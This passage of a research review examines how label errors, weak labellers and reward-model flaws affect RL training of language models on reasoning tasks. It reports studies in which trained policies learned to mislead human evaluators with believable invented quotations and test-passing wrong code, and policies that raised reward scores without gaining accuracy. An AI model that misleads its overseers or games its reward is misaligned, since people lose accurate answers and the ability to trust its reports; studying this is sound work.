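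Random reference answers did even more harm. Using arbitrary whole numbers as the answer key left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Most of these labels should have had no effect, because no sampled answer would match them. But when one answer in a group of 16 does match, it gets an advantage of +3.87, so these rare matches may have strongly influenced training.

Human errors can be as harmful. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the reference queries by hand. One author proposed each correction and another checked it. They changed 372 of the 600, or 62%. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when they trained on the corrected version than on the original. Zhu and Kang also tested the models on corrected questions, so a model trained on the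 original errors got no credit for repeating them.

### Why the studies disagree

The table gives the loss from label errors in each experiment that reports it. The studies used different tasks, so comparing the rows shows only roughly how the type of error affects the loss.

| Study and policy | Type of error | Share | Loss against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Group inverted, chosen afresh | 20% | Under 1 point |
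| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Single test results inverted | 10% | 3.2 points |
| Zhu and Kang, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Model's own mistakes in the key | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Model's own mistakes in the key | 100% | 9.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang, five models | Human mistakes in the key | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

The harm from wrong labels also depends on the base model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted up to 90% of the reference answers for Qwen and Llama models. Qwen models could still improve on mathematics and science with noisy rewards. Once at least half of the labels were wrong, Llama got worse results on mathematics, and Qwen got worse results on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training reward rose about as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, which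 suggests that it was memorizing them. Fine-tuning a Llama model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning let it improve despite the noise. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also concludes that tolerance of wrong labels depends on how well the base model already fits the task.

These findings can be consistent with Zhu and Kang's large losses for a Qwen model on mathematics because the two papers use different baselines. Rahman and colleagues count any improvement over the starting model as success, while Zhu and Kang measure how far the model falls short of one trained on clean labels. A strong model can improve when trained on either the right or the wrong answer key because it learns the answer format from both. Zhu and Kang's results with wrong keys fit this explanation, since training raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved when the model was given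 several attempts.

### Errors in the reward model's training labels

A reward model sees many labels before the policy sees any of its scores, so it can average out random errors. Suppose labellers flip a share e of the correctness labels at random. A reward model trained with cross-entropy then learns to predict

e + (1 − 2e) · P(correct)

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the reward model gives an answer that is certainly right a score of 0.8 and one that is certainly wrong a score of 0.2. The scores are closer together, but the ranking stays the same, and GRPO restores the spread when it divides by the standard deviation. So with enough data, random label errors would do no harm. With limited data, the scores are less precise, and a reward model that trains for too long can memorize the wrong labels.

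Averaging works only for independent errors. Cobbe and colleagues labelled 100 solutions to each problem against one reference answer. A mistake in that reference would mislabel every correct solution to that problem, so the reward model has to average over problems instead, and it has far fewer problems than solutions. If the labelling program always rejects unsimplified fractions, the reward model will learn to reject them too.

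Most deliberate tests of label errors in reward models use preference labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, flips 20% or 40% of the labels in separate experiments on reward models and direct preference training, but it measures win rates in dialogue and summarization, which are weak evidence about reasoning. Preference labels also need only one error rate because, as *ROPO* (2024) points out, swapping the two answers in a pair swaps the correct label. Correctness labels need separate rates for false positives and false negatives.

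*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that the win rate falls faster as the share of wrong labels grows. Below 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong but did harm at 50%, where labels contain no information.

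DPO has no separate reward model, so the policy itself has to average out label errors. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's preference accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand errors, fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Its advantage over DPO grew from 2.6 to 3.6 points, so most of it didn't depend on the added errors, though the original labels surely contained some errors too.

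### Correcting for known error rates

If a judge's error rates are known, a formula can undo their average effect. Write ρ₀ for the false-positive rate, ρ₁ for the false-negative rate and R for the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The "backward" correction of Cai and colleagues replaces the reward with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then ρ₀ is 0.2 and ρ₁ is 0.1. The corrected reward is 0.8/0.7 = 1.143 for an accepted answer and −0.2/0.7 = −0.286 for a rejected one. On average, a right answer gets 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 and a wrong one gets 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect judge would give. However, the corrected rewards vary more from one answer to the next, and this variation becomes severe as the two error rates approach a total of 1.

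The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁, which is 0.1 here. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by ρ₁ = 0.1 and for each rejected answer by ρ₁ − 1 = −0.9. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for right answers and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works by making wrong answers less likely.

Ordinary GRPO cancels both corrections, because normalizing within the group gives rewards of 1.143 and −0.286 the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by each group's standard deviation. In their test with format-dependent errors, the backward correction reached 31.2% and the forward correction 31.9%, compared with 17.6% for uncorrected GRPO.

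It is unclear how much of this gain comes from correcting for the error rates. The backward method still subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group, which cancels ρ₀. Dividing by 0.7 then only makes every update 1.43 times as large, so the corrected and uncorrected runs differ mainly in how they scale the updates. A run with the new scaling but no correction would show how much the error rates contribute.

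In practice, someone also has to estimate the rates. Cai and colleagues had TinyV, a small language-model judge, recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and they estimated ρ₁ during training from the rejections it overturned. The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
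| No training | 20.3% | 25.2% | 12.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 41.1% | 15.9% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 29.6% | 8.7% |
| Checker, with appeals to TinyV | 30.1% | 39.3% | 14.1% |
| The same appeals, with forward correction | 33.7% | 43.1% | 17.3% |

All three policies did worse when trained with TinyV's reversals accepted directly than with the plain checker alone, perhaps because this also accepted some wrong answers as correct. Using the same reversals to estimate an error rate improved on the checker by 1.4 to 2.1 points.

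Zhu and Kang found no such benefit for errors in the answer key. With half of the reference answers wrong, they tested the forward correction, using the true error rates, and four other modified algorithms. None was consistently better than GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. This makes sense because the formulas assume that every right answer has the same chance of being rejected. With a wrong key, that chance is near 100% on some problems and near zero on the rest, so the average rate is wrong for both groups. For preference labels, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) likewise assumes a known flip rate, which developers have to find in practice by trying several values on held-out data.

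### More labels or cleaner ones?

Having several labellers judge each answer can reduce random errors. If each labeller errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. Keeping only the answers on which two labellers agree lowers the error rate to 5.9%, but discards 32% of the answers.

Both methods use judgements that could have been made on new answers. Flipping a random fraction e of the labels multiplies the average difference between the labels of right and wrong answers by 1 − 2e. Matching the precision of clean labels therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped. The table applies this rule to a budget of 300 judgements.

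| Use of 300 judgements | Labels kept | Wrong | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each on 300 answers | 300 | 20% | 108 |
| Two each on 150 answers, keeping agreements | 102 | 5.9% | 79 |
| Three each on 100 answers, majority vote | 100 | 10.4% | 63 |

When training a reward model, it is better to buy new answers if they are cheap and the label errors are random. This also holds at an error rate of 40%. Filtering by agreement may also discard the hardest answers, which the reward model could have learned the most from.

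Adding more labels or labellers will not help if the labellers make the same mistakes, as the language-model judges in Iyengar's experiment often did. More data can even make matters worse, as it did under the simple text-matching rule in Su and colleagues' experiment.

When an answer key rewards the policy directly, the evidence favors correcting wrong labels. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 database questions, which raised every model's score by at least 5.7 points. But they kept the number of questions fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same effort on more uncorrected questions would have helped as much.

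Some policies need so few labels that each one can be checked carefully. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on just eight mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points before the training reward levelled off. At the same point in training, a run with 2,048 problems did no better on average on their mathematics tests. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully. Rahman and colleagues chose the eight from problems that the policy solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, and finding such problems requires reference answers for a larger set.

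## What if the labellers cannot tell what is correct?

When labellers can't tell which answers are correct, they approve the ones that look correct, and a reward model trained on their labels learns to reward answers that look correct. Training a language model against that reward model may make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The best-known experiment to report this outcome had serious flaws, and when other researchers fixed them in one of its settings, accuracy rose. Some training methods avoid asking people to judge what they can't. The most promising one for mathematics is to collect labels on easy problems and use the resulting reward model on hard ones.

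### Who labelled the solutions

Most reward models for mathematics learned from labels made by a program that compared final answers with a key, so they didn't depend on a labeller's skill. The people who made the two main sets of human step labels had a lot of help.

Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators the reference solution next to the model's solution. The problems were at grade-school level, so the reasoning was about as easy to judge as written reasoning can be. The researchers collected a second set of labels for a fifth of the solutions to measure agreement. They then dropped the labels of annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

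Even with the reference solution, annotators often disagreed about whether a solution contained a mistake. To test the finished models, Uesato and colleagues had two people check each of 200 solutions per model, all with correct final answers. For the fine-tuned policy with majority voting, both annotators found a mistake in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%. So in nearly three quarters of the solutions where anyone found a mistake, only one annotator did.

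The problems in PRM800K, OpenAI's set of step labels, are much harder. Lightman and colleagues gave the labellers the correct final answer, which can help them notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. Applicants had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of labelling and dropped labellers whose work declined too much.

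"Let's Verify Step by Step" reports collecting 1,085,590 labels and training on about 800,000 of them. The discarded quarter were labels used for quality control and labels on tasks that the labeller couldn't complete, so that fraction doesn't measure disagreement. The 75% threshold was only the minimum for admitting labellers, so it isn't an estimate of their accuracy.

Knowing the final answer probably helped the labellers a great deal, as it did the language-model judges in Yan and colleagues' tests. So we can't learn from the two datasets how well people label solutions when nobody knows the answer, which is when a learned reward would be most useful.

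### Expert and non-expert labels

To test directly whether labellers' expertise matters, researchers could have experts and non-experts label the same solutions, train one policy on each set of labels, and compare the policies' accuracy. Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues did this.

Zhu and Kang's work on database questions comes closest to testing this. All five of their models did better after training on carefully corrected queries than on the original annotators' queries. But the experiment used the queries as an answer key to reward the policy directly, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from the annotators' errors a reward model would have averaged out.

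### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people have too little time to check an answer properly. It compares people's judgements with the known correct answers on two tasks.

One task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues reduced the options to two, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

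They trained policies of 7 billion parameters with PPO, using three different rewards:

- For QuALITY, a reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and the arguments for them. These are correctness labels, made by people who could be wrong.
- Also for QuALITY, a general reward model learned from 38,716 preferences between chatbot answers, which users of the Chatbot Arena website had supplied.
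- For APPS, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This is a weak answer checker with no learned parts, meant to imitate people, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated with people's judgements (0.59) almost as well as these correlated with one another (0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Wen and colleagues screened out careless applicants and paid more for correct judgements. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. The table shows how often they were wrong, and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

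| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, model of correctness judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| QuALITY, model of chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed, while approval rose in all three settings. The evaluators tried at least as hard on the trained policy's programs, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests.

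The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the policy often supported a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed.

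After the policy was trained against a reward model of correctness judgements, evaluators misjudged its answers to two-option questions 58.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. If about half of the policy's answers were right, evaluators accepted roughly 48% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. This estimate is rough because the 65% comes only from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, and because unsure evaluators were counted as rejecting the answer. Still, a reward model that learned from such labels would favor wrong answers, so training against it should lower accuracy.

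Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on true correctness. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. PPO could therefore improve these policies, and the problem was the rewards.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a simpler reason why the rewards failed on QuALITY. When they reran the experiment's code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. A policy that always answers "B" is right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly divided between two letters, so its accuracy can't improve.

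The code cut every passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. During PPO, the reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two options, so they could reward it for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage. The model of correctness judgements was also trained without the passages.

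Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY experiment with the reward model based on chat preferences. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the 36% suggests that the appendix counts unfinished answers as wrong.

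To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the other changes but shortened the passages for the policy and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages account for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have stopped the decline. They didn't test these two changes separately.

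The reanalysis undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect, but the results from the human evaluators still hold. The evaluators had the full passage, yet accepted many more wrong answers from the policy after its training. The QuALITY experiment is therefore evidence about a more extreme case, in which a policy trained against a judge that can't check its answers becomes better at misleading people who can check them.

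### The reply, and what remains untested

Chandna and colleagues published their reanalysis with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say the reward models' flaws were part of a design meant to simulate flawed supervision. They say they neither explicitly rewarded deception nor trained the policy on examples of it. They also say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text for every answer, and they cite earlier research on debate in which the judges didn't see the full text either.

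Chandna and colleagues respond that the judges in one of those earlier studies had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. They add that the original paper doesn't mention withholding the passages. The comparison with hurried people is also weak because the evaluators in the experiment had the passage, and before training they were right 57% to 59% of the time. A reward model without the passage has almost nothing but the argument to judge from, so it was probably a worse judge than the people it was meant to imitate.

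Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether their more accurate policy would also be better at defending its wrong answers. They also didn't rerun the QuALITY experiment with the reward model of correctness judgements, which is the setting closest to training on correctness labels.

They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result therefore holds up better than the other two, although with ten evaluators it barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). It also involves no reward model, so it is better evidence about weak tests than about unreliable labels.

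### Labels from a weaker model

A strong policy might write solutions that no available labeller can judge reliably. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human labeller. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

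PGR = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller)

The student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the weak labeller is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5.

A student that learned to copy its labeller perfectly would have a PGR of zero. On a range of language tasks, such as common-sense reasoning, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because the strong model already knows a lot about these tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions increased the PGR to nearly 80%.

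The method did worst at training reward models. Burns and colleagues tested it on the data OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT's reward models, with a student at the level of GPT-3.5, and called the generalization "particularly poor". Fine-tuning the student on unlabelled text beforehand helped most, but the student still fell far short of the ceiling. They conclude that RLHF without further improvements will probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

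It is unclear how far this applies to correctness labels in mathematics. ChatGPT's reward models were presumably trained on preferences between chat answers, and a strong model may be better at judging whether a calculation is right than at predicting which answer a user will like. But judging a multi-step solution is harder than most of the language tasks on which the method did well.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so a future student model may imitate a human labeller's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. Also, the strong models' training text already included examples of people performing these tasks well, which won't be true of tasks that no person can do.

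Averaging also protects less here than it does against random label errors, because a weak labeller's mistakes depend on the example, and a student that trains for long enough can learn to predict them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theoretical upper and lower bounds on the student's error. It finds that the weak labeller must itself generalize well and give realistic probabilities, and that the student must not train too long on its labels.

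The paper also proves a more encouraging result for a different setting, in which the models predict quantities. Under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ labeller's error − disagreement between student and labeller

A student that agrees with its labeller on everything after training has no guaranteed advantage over it. The more the student disagrees, the larger the guaranteed advantage, because under these assumptions its disagreements bring it closer to the truth. Without these assumptions, a student could also disagree because it has learned something false.

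These results concern judges, not policies trained against them, and such a policy would adapt to the judge's remaining mistakes. The labeller would also get worse at spotting wrong answers as the policy improved. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge caught far fewer wrong answers as the model writing them got stronger.

### Labels on easy problems only

Another approach is to collect labels only where people can judge reliably. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on MATH, whose problems are rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. They used solutions and labels for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained the reward model on the easy problems and then used it to score solutions to the hard ones.

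They expected a reward model to transfer to harder problems better than a policy does, since judging a solution should be easier than writing one. But policies that imitated only solutions to easy problems also did fairly well. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, which covers all five difficulty levels, with one greedily decoded answer per problem. The policies are versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

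| Policy and source of the solutions | Fine-tuned on all levels | Fine-tuned on levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B, PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Llemma 7B, MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Llemma 34B, PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Llemma 34B, MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out the hard solutions lowered the score by at most 3.2 points. That average understates the loss on hard problems, because the test also includes easy ones. Slightly more than half of MATH is at levels 4 and 5, so if the whole loss fell on those problems, the score on them would drop by nearly 6 points.

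Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7B policy against a reward model that had been trained on easy problems and scored each step of a solution. The policy reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for a 7B policy that had imitated solutions at every level of difficulty. They report that training with labels on easy problems alone could also beat reinforcement learning with an answer checker on problems of all levels.

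Selection again gave the highest score. A 34B policy reached 52.5% when a reward model trained on easy problems helped choose among 1,024 solutions. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.4%, even for policies fine-tuned on all levels. Part of the difference may come from the larger number of solutions.

This is direct evidence that labellers don't need to be able to judge every problem the policy trains on. The jump in difficulty was limited, though. Levels 4 and 5 are still competition problems with known solutions, and Llemma's earlier training data probably included similar ones. Sun and colleagues' validation problems also covered all five levels, so if they used these to choose settings, answers to hard problems had some influence on the results. It is much less certain that a reward model trained on problems people can solve would also work on problems nobody can solve.

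### Help for the labeller

Labellers may also be able to judge harder work with help. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help that researchers have tried, including critiques written by a language model, automatically generated tests, splitting a task into parts, and debate between models. They note that Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors in 2022, but that most of the other research lacks such tests. These tests matter because a policy trained against a reward model may make fewer of the obvious errors that labellers would catch without help.

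The number of errors that labellers find is also an incomplete measure of whether critiques help, because critiques may lead labellers to reject right answers as well. Suppose the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, and labellers accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Then 39% of the answers they accept are right. If critiques lead them to reject half of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, the share rises to 56%. But if the critic objects to every answer, and labellers also reject half of the right answers they would otherwise have accepted, the share falls back to 39%, even though they catch just as many errors.

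Wen and colleagues' programming study shows that helping labellers can fail when the help resembles the training reward. The evaluators could write tests and run the programs, which is more help than most labellers get. But the policy had been trained to pass simple tests, and the evaluators wrote simple tests. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

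Help that draws on more information may be more useful. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full QuALITY passages, it chose the right answer 92% to 95% of the time, far more often than evaluators who had three minutes. The comparison isn't exact, because the evaluators also had to deal with a possibly misleading argument. But a hurried labeller could probably have done better by asking a model that had read the whole passage. This only works while some model can be trusted to do the task, and a developer who has such a model could also use it to supply the labels.

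Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers from the policy's internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They started with a published method that had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than guessing on the policies from their own experiment.

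## When does training against a reward model stop helping or lower accuracy?

Training stops helping when the answers that raise the reward model's score are no longer the correct ones. How soon this happens varies widely. In experiments with simulated preferences, larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. In mathematics, one policy's accuracy fell 16 points even though its reward model had access to the known answers. Reward models' benchmark scores are poor predictors of such declines, so the safest check is to keep measuring the policy's accuracy on problems with known answers.

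### Too many candidates

The simplest case of the problem is using a verifier only to select among candidate solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their verifier peaked at 400 candidates per problem. They attribute the decline beyond that point to incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to find.

If one in every 1,000 solutions to a problem is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, a set of 100 candidates has a 10% chance of containing at least one such solution. The chance rises to 33% with 400 candidates and 96% with 3,200. Each extra candidate also helps less as the set grows, because the first hundred already include a correct solution to most of the problems the policy can solve.

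Cobbe and colleagues got better results when they chose the final answer by a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. In the example, 3,200 candidates would include about three misleading solutions. One of them would usually rank first, but three votes out of 30 would rarely decide the answer.

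### Measuring the decline

Overoptimization is expensive to measure when only people can judge whether the answers have improved. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing human labellers with a 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers written by the policy. They then used the proxies for best-of-N selection or PPO and tracked the gold score.

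The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of these runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

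The table applies the reinforcement-learning formula with illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −0.62 |

The gain is largest at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is 4.5 here, and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. In the experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would see it more than double after the peak while the entire gain disappeared. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little of the gain.

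With reinforcement learning, larger proxies had nearly the same α but a smaller β. In the example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 0.90 to 1.55. More training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

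A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Larger policies also gained less in Hou and colleagues' experiments. The similar peaks suggest that faster exploitation of the reward model doesn't explain the smaller gains, though the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

Best-of-N selection moves the policy only a limited distance, with a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5 for 400 candidates and 10 for 60,000. By the formula for best-of-N's gain, that gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If the formula applied to the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, losing the whole gain would take more than a billion candidates. A training run can pass its peak much more easily because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

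These experiments measured simulated preferences, not correctness. The gold and proxy models were both based on GPT-3, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. But the pattern also appears outside this setup, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality.

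### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the scores doesn't explain a decline. Suppose that the true score and the reward model's error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that the expected true gain is then

true gain = proxy gain × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

If the reward model's error has half the variance of the true score, a gain of 3 in the proxy score means a gain of 2 in the true score. The policy improves less than its proxy score does, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

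A decline can happen when the policy's answers drift away from the kind that the reward model learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training will then make answers longer even after the extra length stops helping. They think this kind of drift caused most of the decline in their experiments.

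Policies can also learn to produce features that often accompany good answers but don't make them good. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), several studies found that policies trained on mathematics raised their reward scores without improving accuracy, either by adding many correct but unnecessary steps or by writing very few steps.

Rare, large errors in the reward model are a third cause, because strong optimization favors the highest scores. In a best-of-N example from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the prompt was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a rambling sentence about a tornado highest. That sentence's proxy score was almost four times that of "A sponge", but its gold score was below the starting policy's average.

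A flawed reward model doesn't always lower accuracy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every score is harmless, because the ranking stays the same. The harm depends on whether the errors raise the scores of the answers that training makes more likely.

### Declines on reasoning tasks

*Cooper* (2025) reports the clearest decline in mathematical accuracy. Hong, Yan and colleagues built a reward model that received the problem, the known answer and a solution. They trained it on about 58,700 solutions from 11 language models, keeping only those on which a rule-based checker and a language-model judge agreed. It classified 89.4% of the responses in VerifyBench correctly. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different rewards.

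| Reward | Average accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% |
| Reward model, kept fixed | 38.9% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% |
| Reward model, updated during training | 58.0% |

Training against the fixed reward model lowered accuracy by 16 points, even though the reward model had access to the known answers. A reference-free reward model, which lacks those answers, would have less protection against exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no such decline with their reference-free judge, but the judge was much larger than the policy and their run was short.

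In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO training on legal reasoning lowered accuracy by 43 points while the training reward rose. Of 320 held-out questions, the policy went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test of 84 questions, accuracy fell within the first tenth of the run, from 50% after 15 training steps to 33% after 45.

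*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reported later declines in policies trained with rubric-based rewards and tested on tasks outside their training data. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell by about 3 points while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Rewards with no learned parts can cause the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the known answer, as the reward for a search agent. The score stayed around 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

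### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes its reasons before its verdict, but training usually rewards only the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. o3 identified that the other response broke the limit, whereas o3-mini favoured the chosen response for its emoji and for labelling its advertisements as under 100 characters. A policy trained against a judge like o3-mini could learn to claim that it has followed an instruction when it hasn't.

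*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge model reaches the right verdict with reasons that don't match a reference explanation, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare the two. It called these verdicts "spuriously correct". Training Qwen3-14B as a judge by rewarding it only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts that were spurious from 40.0% to 46.9%. The paper's R-Align method, which rewarded the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right, gave 76.3% accuracy and lowered the spurious share to 29.2%.

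Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B policies on chat prompts against different judges. The table shows the policies' scores on four reasoning tests.

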